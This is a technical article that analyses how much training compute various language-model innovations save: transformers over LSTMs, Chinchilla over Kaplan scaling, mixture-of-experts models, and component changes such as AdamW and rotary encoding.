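### Rebuilding the gains up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the 22,000x saving from the 2024 trend estimate specific inventions could explain. They extended their fitted lines to the budgets of each year's largest models, then multiplied the resulting gains by those from a few other improvements, taken from their own tests and the literature.

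They estimate the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77x for 2017 budgets. This is somewhat higher than the 60x that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the transformer, and higher than the 20x to 50x in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

By 2023 the largest training budgets in the researchers' trend had reached about 10^22 FLOP, and the improvements together gave a 3,360x gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better split of compute between model size and data, also helped more at larger budgets. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total and the transformer alone about 72%.

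The total works out to about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. It falls short of 22,000x by a factor of six or seven, and better data or many small improvements might explain the gap. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, so revising the analysis alone halved the estimate.

The total also depends on which model's budget the researchers held fixed. They define the gain function by the old method's budget, but the 352x seems to use the transformer's. Dividing the 3,360x total by the 2x they allow for mixture-of-experts models leaves about 1,700x for the step from the LSTM to a modern transformer. The table gives 380x for that step if 10^22 FLOP is the LSTM's budget, and 3,800x if it is the transformer's. (The reconstruction probably lands below 3,800x because it builds on a separate fit to the older transformer.) With the LSTM's budget fixed throughout, the total would be closer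 to 800x.

Either choice is valid, but the smaller figure is the relevant one for how much less training compute an old capability now requires. The larger one describes how far ahead a model trained today would be.

### How far off the slopes could be

All of these large gains come from extending fitted lines well beyond the data. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude below the budgets of 2023. The LSTM's line has even less support, since the largest LSTM run used about 3 × 10^16 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That line doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 10^18 FLOP, so even the 29x gain seems to rely on some extrapolation.

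Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the slopes would matter. They kept the gain at 10^16 FLOP fixed and made the 0.026 gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, a change of less than 0.007. The total fell from 3,360x to 485x with the smaller gap and rose to 35,860x with the larger one.

The 22,000x estimate lies inside that range, and so does a figure about 45 times lower. The reconstruction shows that one invention with a steeper slope could explain most of the measured progress, but it can't confirm that this happened. Estimates of the gains at smaller budgets are less uncertain. If the same 25% error is all in the LSTM's exponent, the saving is between about 21x and 40x for an LSTM budget of 10^18 FLOP, compared with 140x to 990x at 10^22.

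An error of that size is quite possible. For transformers, Gundlach and colleagues could check their exponent against other work, including a study by Porian and colleagues that found values from 0.092 to 0.106. That range is twice as wide as the change in the sensitivity test. Some errors would affect both networks equally and leave the gap unchanged, since the data and tokens were the same. But an LSTM badly tuned at larger sizes would make the gap look too wide.

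The researchers found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, whereas people have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Equal tuning effort within one experiment doesn't make up for that. Removing dropout, for example, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted line, the same reduction would take about eight times the compute, as much as the transformer's whole advantage at 10^16 FLOP. A better setting would shift the line without changing its slope if it helped equally at every size, but would make the line steeper if it helped larger LSTMs more. Nobody has searched thoroughly enough to rule out a setting of the second kind.

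The LSTM also had only one layer at every size. That was reasonable for the models actually trained, since earlier work had found that one layer does best at about 10 million parameters. But Droppo and Elibol got the best results by adding a layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, the much larger LSTMs that the extended line is supposed to represent would have many layers. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs got deeper as they grew and still had a shallower slope than transformers, so depth probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

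The short texts could bias the result either way. With only 128 tokens in view, a transformer can gain little from distant text, so longer texts might widen the gap. But the LSTM's training traced each error back through at most 32 tokens, which made it harder for the LSTM to learn what to remember for longer.

Some evidence suggests that the slopes do not differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 machine translation study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that loss fell at a similar rate with more data for transformers and for a network that mixed transformer and LSTM parts. That study measured data rather than compute, and its mixed network still used attention, so it conflicts with the new result less than it first appears to. Considering this evidence together with the speech experiments, the transformer's slope is likely steeper, but how much steeper is far less certain.

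### Newer recurrent networks

If recurrence itself caused the shallow slope, newer recurrent networks should have a shallow slope too. Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. One of these is xLSTM, which *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares with transformers at much larger budgets.

An xLSTM still carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, but the memory is a set of grids instead of a list. A 256 by 256 grid holds 65,536 numbers, as many as the transformer layer in the earlier example. The network can also process the tokens of a training text in parallel, and it alternates its memory layers with the kind of feed-forward layers that transformers use.

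Beck and colleagues did 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, at budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every budget, and loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both architectures. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the scaling exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. With 220 tokens per parameter, they were 0.047 and 0.048.

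These exponents aren't comparable with 0.067 and 0.093, because Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor. Fitting this way can hide a real difference. Applied to the curves of Gundlach and colleagues between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, it gives an exponent of 0.030 for the LSTM and 0.031 for the transformer, even though the transformer's gain more than triples over that range. A network with a lower loss is closer to the floor, so its curve looks flatter than it really is.

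xLSTM's lead over the whole range is more telling. If xLSTM had the old LSTM's disadvantage in slope, it would have lost ground to the transformer by a factor of about 18 between the smallest and largest budgets, and could have stayed ahead only by starting with an enormous lead. So its slope is probably close to the transformer's, at least above 10^18 FLOP.

These results warrant some caution because several of the researchers helped to develop xLSTM. Their main comparison also used texts of 8,192 tokens, where attention requires a lot of computation, and they counted all of it. xLSTM's advantage grew with the length of the text, so a comparison on short texts would be less favourable to it, though it still came out ahead at 2,048 tokens, the shortest length they tried.

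Beck and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that several networks whose computation grows only in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers. Poli and colleagues (2024) found that hybrids of such networks with transformers could do better than transformers alone.

The transformer's growing gain over the old LSTM is still part of the history of progress, because developers in 2017 did not have xLSTM. But the newer results make it unlikely that recurrence itself was the problem. The old design's small memory is a more likely cause, perhaps along with poor tuning. The results also suggest that the next change of architecture need not favour large developers in the same way. On this evidence, a developer who moves from a transformer to xLSTM today would save a roughly similar share of compute at 10^19 FLOP as at 10^22.

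## From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues includes another gain that grew with training budgets. It came from changing how developers split compute between model size and data, and it required no new network.

Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so on a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the data. For example, 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 12 billion tokens, or one with 645 million parameters on 26 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't learn everything in its data, while one that is too large is trained on too little text to make use of its size. The best split has to be found by experiment.

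### Two rules for splitting the budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that, for training compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. The result, which became known as the Kaplan rule, influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

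Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data. Optimal model size grew with compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, so size and data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, both should be roughly three times larger. In practice, this Chinchilla rule means training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

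They tested the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOP, where a model of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.7 billion, the size they took Kaplan's rule to recommend. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. (It also used a better optimizer, so the new split may not explain the whole difference.)

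### Why Kaplan's fit went wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its flaws one at a time. Their models had 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their budgets ran from about 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly the range Kaplan had used. Their reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84 for model size, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

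The first flaw was that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, and the compute used by the final layer, which converts those lists into predictions. These parts are a negligible share of a large model but can make up most of a small one. Counting the final layer's compute lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The warmup was also too long. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and Kaplan and colleagues did so over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. With 10^16 FLOP, a 10-million-parameter model can train on only about 170 million tokens, so its training would end about a tenth of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore needed extra data to get past the warmup, which made the need for data appear to grow slowly with compute. Scaling the warmup with model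 size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training. Correcting that schedule moved the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

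In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They assumed Chinchilla's loss formula was correct, excluded the embedding parameters, and fitted a curve over the model sizes Kaplan had used, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Their explanation differs from that of Porian and colleagues partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the higher original value. In both accounts, Kaplan's rule was wrong because it extrapolated a pattern specific to small models.

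Small runs could have given the right answer, though. Porian and colleagues used their corrected experiments to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's budget, which was more than 20,000 times their largest. Their prediction was within 15% of the size DeepMind had chosen.

### Deriving the gain

The gain from switching rules follows from the Chinchilla loss formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs:

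L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Gundlach and colleagues take this formula as true for any split of the budget. The best split then gives a reducible loss that falls as C^(-0.154). Turning this around gives the least compute that can reach a loss L:

C_min = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

To find the gain, they allocate a budget C by Kaplan's rule, calculate the resulting loss with the formula, and divide C by the least compute that could reach that loss. C is the budget under the old rule, as in their comparison of transformers and LSTMs.

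With 10^22 FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The limited model size adds 0.10 to the loss and the limited data adds 0.44, so the reducible loss is 0.54. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens reaches the same loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of 3.4x.

Epoch AI later reanalysed DeepMind's data and published corrected constants, which Pearce and Song list. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the corrected constants. The splits in the third column come from the original formula, in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with compute instead of staying at 20.

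| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Kaplan's split (parameters, tokens) | Chinchilla's split (parameters, tokens) | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6x | 2.1x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 50 million, 3.3 billion | 81 million, 2.1 billion | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 645 million, 26 billion | 1.2x | 1.1x |
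| 10^22 FLOP | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4x | 2.2x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18x | 7.8x |

As the training budget increases, the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's first shrinks and then grows. With the original constants, the two rules recommend the same split between parameters and data at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so switching saves nothing there. Above that budget, Kaplan's rule gives models that are too large for their data. By 10^24 FLOP, about nine tenths of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule comes from limited data, so most of the extra parameters are wasted.

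The 2.6x gain at 10^16 FLOP is mostly an artefact of treating Kaplan's 1.7 million parameters as the whole model, when his rule excludes embeddings. With Pearce and Song's conversion, the whole model has about 7.4 million parameters and takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to train, and the gain drops to about 1.3x. The formula is also less reliable at this scale, because the smallest runs it is based on used around 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

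The figures at the top of the range are uncertain too. The corrected constants more than halve the gain at 10^24 FLOP, and Chinchilla and Gopher are the only two large runs that tested the rule. It also isn't entirely clear what model size Kaplan's rule gives for a particular budget. At 10^21 FLOP, the version that Gundlach and colleagues use gives 7.7 billion parameters and a gain of 1.8x. Hoffmann and colleagues read the same rule as giving 4.7 billion, which would make the gain 1.3x.

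### What developers actually did

A developer who never followed Kaplan's rule could not gain this much by abandoning it. Ho and colleagues say that GPT-3, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model with 1.4, were close to what the rule recommends. But under the version in the table, GPT-3's compute would have gone to a model with 513 billion parameters trained on only 102 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what recipe the developers of many models used.

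The next table applies the loss formula to the splits that developers actually chose for four large models from before Chinchilla or about the same time. Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes of the first three, and PaLM's token count is calculated from its ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Model | Training compute | Parameters, tokens | Gain over the actual split, original constants | Same, corrected constants | Gain if the developer had followed Kaplan's rule, original constants |
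|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 175 billion, 300 billion | 3.0x | 1.6x | 11x |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 280 billion, 300 billion | 3.9x | 2.0x | 13x |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 530 billion, 270 billion | 6.3x | 2.9x | 17x |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 540 billion, 780 billion | 3.6x | 1.7x | 26x |

All four developers used more data and fewer parameters than Kaplan's rule recommends, so they had much less to gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling. The gain doesn't rise steadily with compute across these models. It is largest for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had the fewest tokens per parameter, and smaller for PaLM, which had the largest budget.

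Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from switching rules at 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 and 4x for models the size of PaLM. Their 4x is close to the 3.6x for PaLM's actual split and far below the 26x for Kaplan's rule. The agreement may be a coincidence, because they used a different method. They used a separate loss formula for each rule, found the lowest loss Kaplan's formula allows at each budget, and calculated the compute needed to reach that loss under Chinchilla's. The two formulas come from different text, tokenized differently, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the tokenization. So some of the gain could come from the difference in data rather than a better split.

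For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 3.7x at a budget of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That budget comes from a trend across notable models and is far below what the largest runs used. With the corrected constants, the gain falls to 2.4x. Using either figure means assuming that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and counting the removal of a mistake as progress. Nobody could have followed the rule before 2020, so for the years from 2012 until then, the right comparison would be with whatever split developers were using. A different bad rule would also give a different curve. Once developers have the right split, they can gain nothing more from this source, however large their budgets become.

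### Training on more data than Chinchilla recommends

Chinchilla's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers also pay to run their models, and the compute needed to produce each token grows with the number of parameters. If many people will use a model, it can be cheaper overall to make it smaller and train it for longer. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described this practice as increasingly common, citing Meta's first two generations of Llama models and Mistral 7B.

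By the Chinchilla formula, a developer who uses ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs about 1.5 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. The resulting model is only 38% as large, so it uses proportionally less compute for each token it produces. In the formula, the training penalty is the same at every budget, and it would reduce a threefold gain from a better split of compute between parameters and tokens to about twofold.

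A developer who deliberately trains a small model for longer uses more training compute than the capability requires. Estimates of progress that compare published models by training compute alone will therefore understate how efficient that developer's methods are.

### The gain at small budgets

Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's saves at most about a fifth of the compute. A developer with such a budget could have ignored the difference between the rules and wasted little compute. At 10^22 FLOP the saving is larger, but only for a developer who had followed Kaplan's rule.

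Some small developers may have been making the opposite mistake. Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient because of hardware limits. A developer who used ten times too many tokens per parameter could save about a third of the compute by switching to Chinchilla's ratio, whether the budget was 10^18 or 10^24 FLOP, but the larger model might not have fitted on their chips.

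The other corrections by Porian and colleagues mattered more at this scale. At their smallest budgets, the shorter warmup and the better optimizer settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, while at their largest budgets neither helped much. On the transformer curve of Gundlach and colleagues, lowering the loss from 5.2 to 4.7 takes about six times as much compute. This gain shrinks as budgets grow, as it does for the invented method Z. A developer would gain this much only after starting with settings as unsuitable for small models as Kaplan's, and one who had already tuned a small model carefully would have gained much less.

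## Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters on every token, so developers have to choose between a bigger model and more data. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters with the same compute per token because it uses only a few of them on each token. Researchers agree that this saves training compute, but their estimates range from 2x at every budget to more than 40x in the largest runs.

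### How the model uses only some of its parameters

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of separate networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The layer does not run the other experts for that token. Researchers call such a model sparse and an ordinary transformer dense.

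In Ling-mini-beta, a trial model from the Chinese company Ant Group, the router sends each token to 12 of 384 experts, and one extra expert processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active for each token. Its training compute is therefore about six times the product of the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) likewise counts only the active part of the network.

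The activation ratio is the share of experts that process each token, which is 3.4% for Ling-mini-beta (13 out of 385) and 100% for a dense model. Granularity measures how finely a developer divides the experts. Halving the size of each expert and sending each token to twice as many experts leaves the compute unchanged but allows more combinations. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of a model that handles three topics in three languages. It needs nine experts (one for each pairing) if each token goes to one expert, but only six (three for topics and three for languages) if each token goes to two.

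### Three estimates of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues use a mixture-of-experts gain of 2x at every budget in their reconstruction, a figure they took from earlier literature and did not test. Some older comparisons give similar figures. DeepSeekMoE, with 2.8 billion active parameters out of 16 billion, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same data, a gain of 2.5x. Forethought argues that 2x is probably too low and that the gain grows with compute, citing two studies that compared sparse and dense models across a range of budgets.

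The more careful of the two studies is *Towards Greater Leverage*, by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, at budgets from about 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and amount of data change with compute, separately for sparse and dense models. Then they varied the activation ratio and granularity and measured the compute-equivalent gain, which they call efficiency leverage.

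At every budget, a lower activation ratio gave a lower loss, all the way down to 0.8%. The best granularity stayed at around 12, which by their definition means experts a sixth as wide as the model. For an activation ratio A, granularity G and training compute C, their fitted law is approximately

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C − 0.117·log G + 0.0167·(log G)²)

The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its predictions. C is most naturally read as the sparse model's budget, since the definition of efficiency leverage starts from the sparse model. More compute makes the exponent more negative, which raises the gain because the number in the first bracket is below 1 for a sparse model.

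For a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, the first bracket in the formula is 0.047. The exponent is −0.42 at 10^19 FLOP, which gives a gain of 3.6x, and −0.65 at 10^22, which gives 7.2x. If those budgets are the dense model's rather than the mixture-of-experts model's, the gains are 3.2x and 6.0x. The next table adds approximate model sizes, using the paper's laws for dividing compute between model size and data. The total parameter counts are based on a ratio of about 20 parameters for each active one, as in Ling-mini-beta.

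| | Sparse model trained with 10^19 FLOP | Sparse model trained with 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 150 million | 5.2 billion |
| Total parameters | 3 billion | 105 billion |
| Training tokens | 11 billion | 320 billion |
| Gain | 3.6x | 7.2x |
| Dense model with the same loss: compute | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Dense model with the same loss: parameters | 440 million | 27 billion |
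| Dense model with the same loss: tokens | 14 billion | 440 billion |

For this design, each hundredfold increase in the sparse model's budget multiplies the gain by 1.6. The transformer's gain over the LSTM depended much more on scale, growing about sixfold for the same increase.

Tian and colleagues fitted the law only to results with a gain below 6x and held back the rest as a check. In their plot, the held-out points lie close to the predictions, though they report no error figure. Because they chose the held-out points by the size of the gain, the check gives little evidence about budgets beyond the range they trained on. A budget of 10^22 FLOP is about 17 times that of their largest run.

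Tian and colleagues tested the law at a larger scale by training the sparse model Ling-mini-beta and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP respectively. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, but scored much lower on one difficult reasoning test (35.7 against 48.0). The dense model used just over 7 times as much compute, close to the 6.5x gain that the law predicts for this design and budget. This is good evidence for the size of the predicted gain at one large budget, but one pair of models isn't enough to determine how the gain changes with scale.

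Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated much larger gains. They ran over 100 experiments, mostly with an activation ratio of 1 in 64, and fitted separate loss formulas for sparse and dense models. A sparse model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, with each at its best size, amount of data and granularity. Above 10^25 FLOP, the gain would exceed 40x.

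The next table compares the three estimates. Except for 20x, the figures for Krajewski and colleagues come from a straight line through their two published gains on a log-log plot.

| Sparse model's budget | Gundlach and colleagues | Tian and colleagues (3.1% activation, granularity 12) | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2x | 2.9x | 15x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2x | 4.6x | 20x |
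| 10^22 FLOP | 2x | 7.2x | 26x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2x | 12x | 35x |

### Why the comparisons disagree

A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues trained sparse and dense models of many sizes on the same 130 billion tokens. It concluded that the sparse models' advantage shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Papers by Krajewski and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the fixed amount of data.

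A sparse model has more capacity than a dense one for the same compute per token, so at a given budget it does best with fewer active parameters and more data. According to the allocation laws in *Towards Greater Leverage*, the optimal amount of data at 10^22 FLOP is about 320 billion tokens for a sparse model and 180 billion for a dense one. With only 130 billion tokens, the sparse model has less data than is optimal above about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the dense one above about 4.9 × 10^21. Making the models bigger without adding data therefore hurts the sparse one sooner. In a fair comparison, each kind of model is trained on its own optimal amount of data.

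The Ling-mini-beta test also used the same data for both models, but this did less harm because the dense model had seven times the compute. By the same allocation laws, the best amounts for those budgets were roughly 230 billion tokens for the sparse model and 330 billion for the dense one, so a trillion tokens was several times too much for both.

The fixed-data explanation is plausible, and it fits the training curves of Tian and colleagues, in which the dense model learned faster at first and the sparse one caught up later. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted supports it less than they suggest. With its published coefficients, the formula predicts that a sparse model will outperform a dense one with the same number of active parameters for any realistic amount of data, so it doesn't reproduce the reversal that Clark and colleagues predicted.

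Data doesn't explain the gap between 4.6x and 20x at 10^20 FLOP, because both teams let it vary. Tian and colleagues point to three other differences:

- They used a different definition of granularity and tested smaller experts.
- They adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout.
- Their basic design activated 1 in 32 experts instead of 1 in 64.

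The sparser design explains little of the gap. The law of Tian and colleagues still gives only about 5.5x with 1 in 64 experts active and the granularity that Krajewski and colleagues found best near 10^20 FLOP. Tuning may matter more, since settings that suit sparse models can make dense ones perform worse.

The 40x figure also depends on a very long extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 3.7 billion parameters on at most 130 billion tokens. If 3.7 billion is the total parameter count, as in their formula, no sparse run used more than about 10^20 FLOP. They also fitted a loss floor of 0.47, far below the 1.7 to 2.0 that others have found on web text. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be impossible under those other fits. Different text and tokenization could explain some of the gap, but it is still a good reason to distrust the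 formula's predictions at the largest budgets.

The law of Tian and colleagues has a different weakness because they fitted loss as a plain power law with no floor. As with xLSTM, this tends to make the better model's curve look too flat, so it is more likely to hide growth in the gain than to make it appear where there is none.

The constant 2x may be about right for very small runs. The law of Tian and colleagues gives 2x at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, near the scale of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, although this extends the law below its tested range. For very sparse models at 10^22 FLOP, 2x is probably too low, and a higher value would raise the total that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. They say that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might have effects that depend on scale.

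### Theory and newer scaling studies

Work from 2026 hasn't settled how fast the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives mathematical limits on the error of an idealized sparse model. These limits fall with active parameters at the same exponent as for a dense network, and the router adds a separate term. This would fit a constant gain, because adding experts could shift the curve without making it steeper.

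But these are worst-case limits, and a real model can do better. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls them a conservative baseline and says that any steeper improvement would have to come from factors the theory omits, such as experts that specialize. The theory is therefore consistent with the growing gain that Tian and colleagues measured, but it doesn't explain that gain.

Other researchers are still adding variables to the scaling laws. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that none of five earlier laws includes all of these variables: total parameters, active parameters, data, granularity and shared experts. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the share of compute going to experts rather than attention should change with the budget. If so, experiments that scale up a fixed design could understate the gain in large runs.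 The effect may be small, since Tian and colleagues saw little change in loss when attention's share of compute varied from 20% to 50%.

### What a small developer can use

Routing is harder in small models partly because the router takes up more of the network. With 512 experts, the router has about 17% as many parameters as the active part of a layer at a model width of 256, but only 2% as many at a width of 2,048. Krajewski and colleagues found that performance got worse when they divided the experts of a 256-wide model too finely. At the finest division they tested, the router had about a million parameters per layer and the active experts had half a million.

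The router also has to spread tokens across the experts, so developers add a penalty during training to stop it from sending most tokens to only a few. When Tian and colleagues weakened this penalty, the loss rose and fewer, larger experts worked better. Small runs also give each expert less data. In the 10^19 FLOP example, an expert would receive only about 340 million tokens on average, compared with 10 billion in the larger run. These difficulties reduce the gain from sparse models but do not remove it, since sparse models still beat dense ones at budgets as low as 10^18 FLOP.

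Memory is a more serious limit, because all the experts have to be available even though each token uses only a few. In the 10^19 FLOP example, the sparse model has 3 billion parameters and the equally good dense model has 440 million. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse model takes about 6 gigabytes and the dense model 0.9. Training needs several times more, since the optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter. The sparse model is seven times as large as its dense equivalent at 10^19 FLOP but only four times as large at 10^22, so the small developer needs a larger relative increase in memory for a smaller saving in compute.

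In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) compared sparse and dense models with memory held fixed. The models had the same total size and the same training compute, about 9 × 10^20 FLOP at 2 billion parameters and 3 × 10^21 FLOP at 7 billion. They trained nearly 200 models at the smaller size and over 50 at the larger, and published the trained models.

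The best sparse models activated about 20% of their parameters and beat the dense ones at both sizes. Tian and colleagues found that the lowest activation ratio is best, which is consistent with this result because they let total size grow as they added experts. With total size fixed, a lower ratio leaves a smaller active network. A model that activates 20% of its parameters can process roughly five times as many tokens as a dense model of the same total size for the same compute. Li and colleagues found that repeating data could supply the extra tokens, so a developer short of text could still benefit.

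They don't report a compute-equivalent gain, but the law of Tian and colleagues gives a rough estimate. With 20% of experts active and a granularity of 12, the gain is about 1.9x at 10^19 FLOP and 2.7x at 10^22 FLOP. A developer who has to keep the model small would therefore save only about half the compute at 10^19 FLOP, while one with plenty of memory could save nearly three quarters.

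## Optimizers and other component changes

Most changes to the transformer since 2017 have saved less compute than mixture of experts can. Developers have moved a normalization step, changed the activation function or adopted a new optimizer, usually for a gain below 2x. On current evidence, these gains mostly hold steady or shrink as training runs grow, so a developer with a small budget can save about the same share of compute as one with a large budget. However, many of the published gains are smaller than claimed.

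### What the components do

An optimizer determines how a model's parameters change in response to its errors during training. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them from becoming too large or too small. Positional encoding adds information about each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. An activation function makes a feed-forward network's calculations nonlinear, so the network can learn more complicated patterns.

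The 2017 transformer normalized its numbers after each attention and feed-forward step, and marked positions by adding wave patterns to the token vectors. Modern transformers normalize before each step, usually with a simpler formula called RMSNorm. They also use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. SwiGLU, a common modern activation function, multiplies one set of numbers by another that acts as a gate, while the older GeLU transforms each number separately.

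The simplest optimizer is SGD (stochastic gradient descent). After each batch of text, it computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the gradient, so parameters with tiny gradients barely move. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, which gives all parameters steps of roughly similar size. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

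### Swapping out one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested these components with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and tried several learning rates for each version. They measured the gains at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. At 20 tokens per parameter, each run used about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

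| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of wave-pattern positions | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of the older formula | 1.09x |
| One common learning-rate schedule instead of another | Under 1.05x |

The figures depend on the setup. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 44%, while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports 70% and an earlier study reports 10% to 30%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to vary with text length, which was only 128 tokens in their runs.

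The optimizer comparison used small batches and other settings that a recent study had found to suit SGD. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 texts, or about 16,000 tokens. Developers of large models use far bigger batches to keep many chips in use, so the 1.67x figure may understate AdamW's benefit for them.

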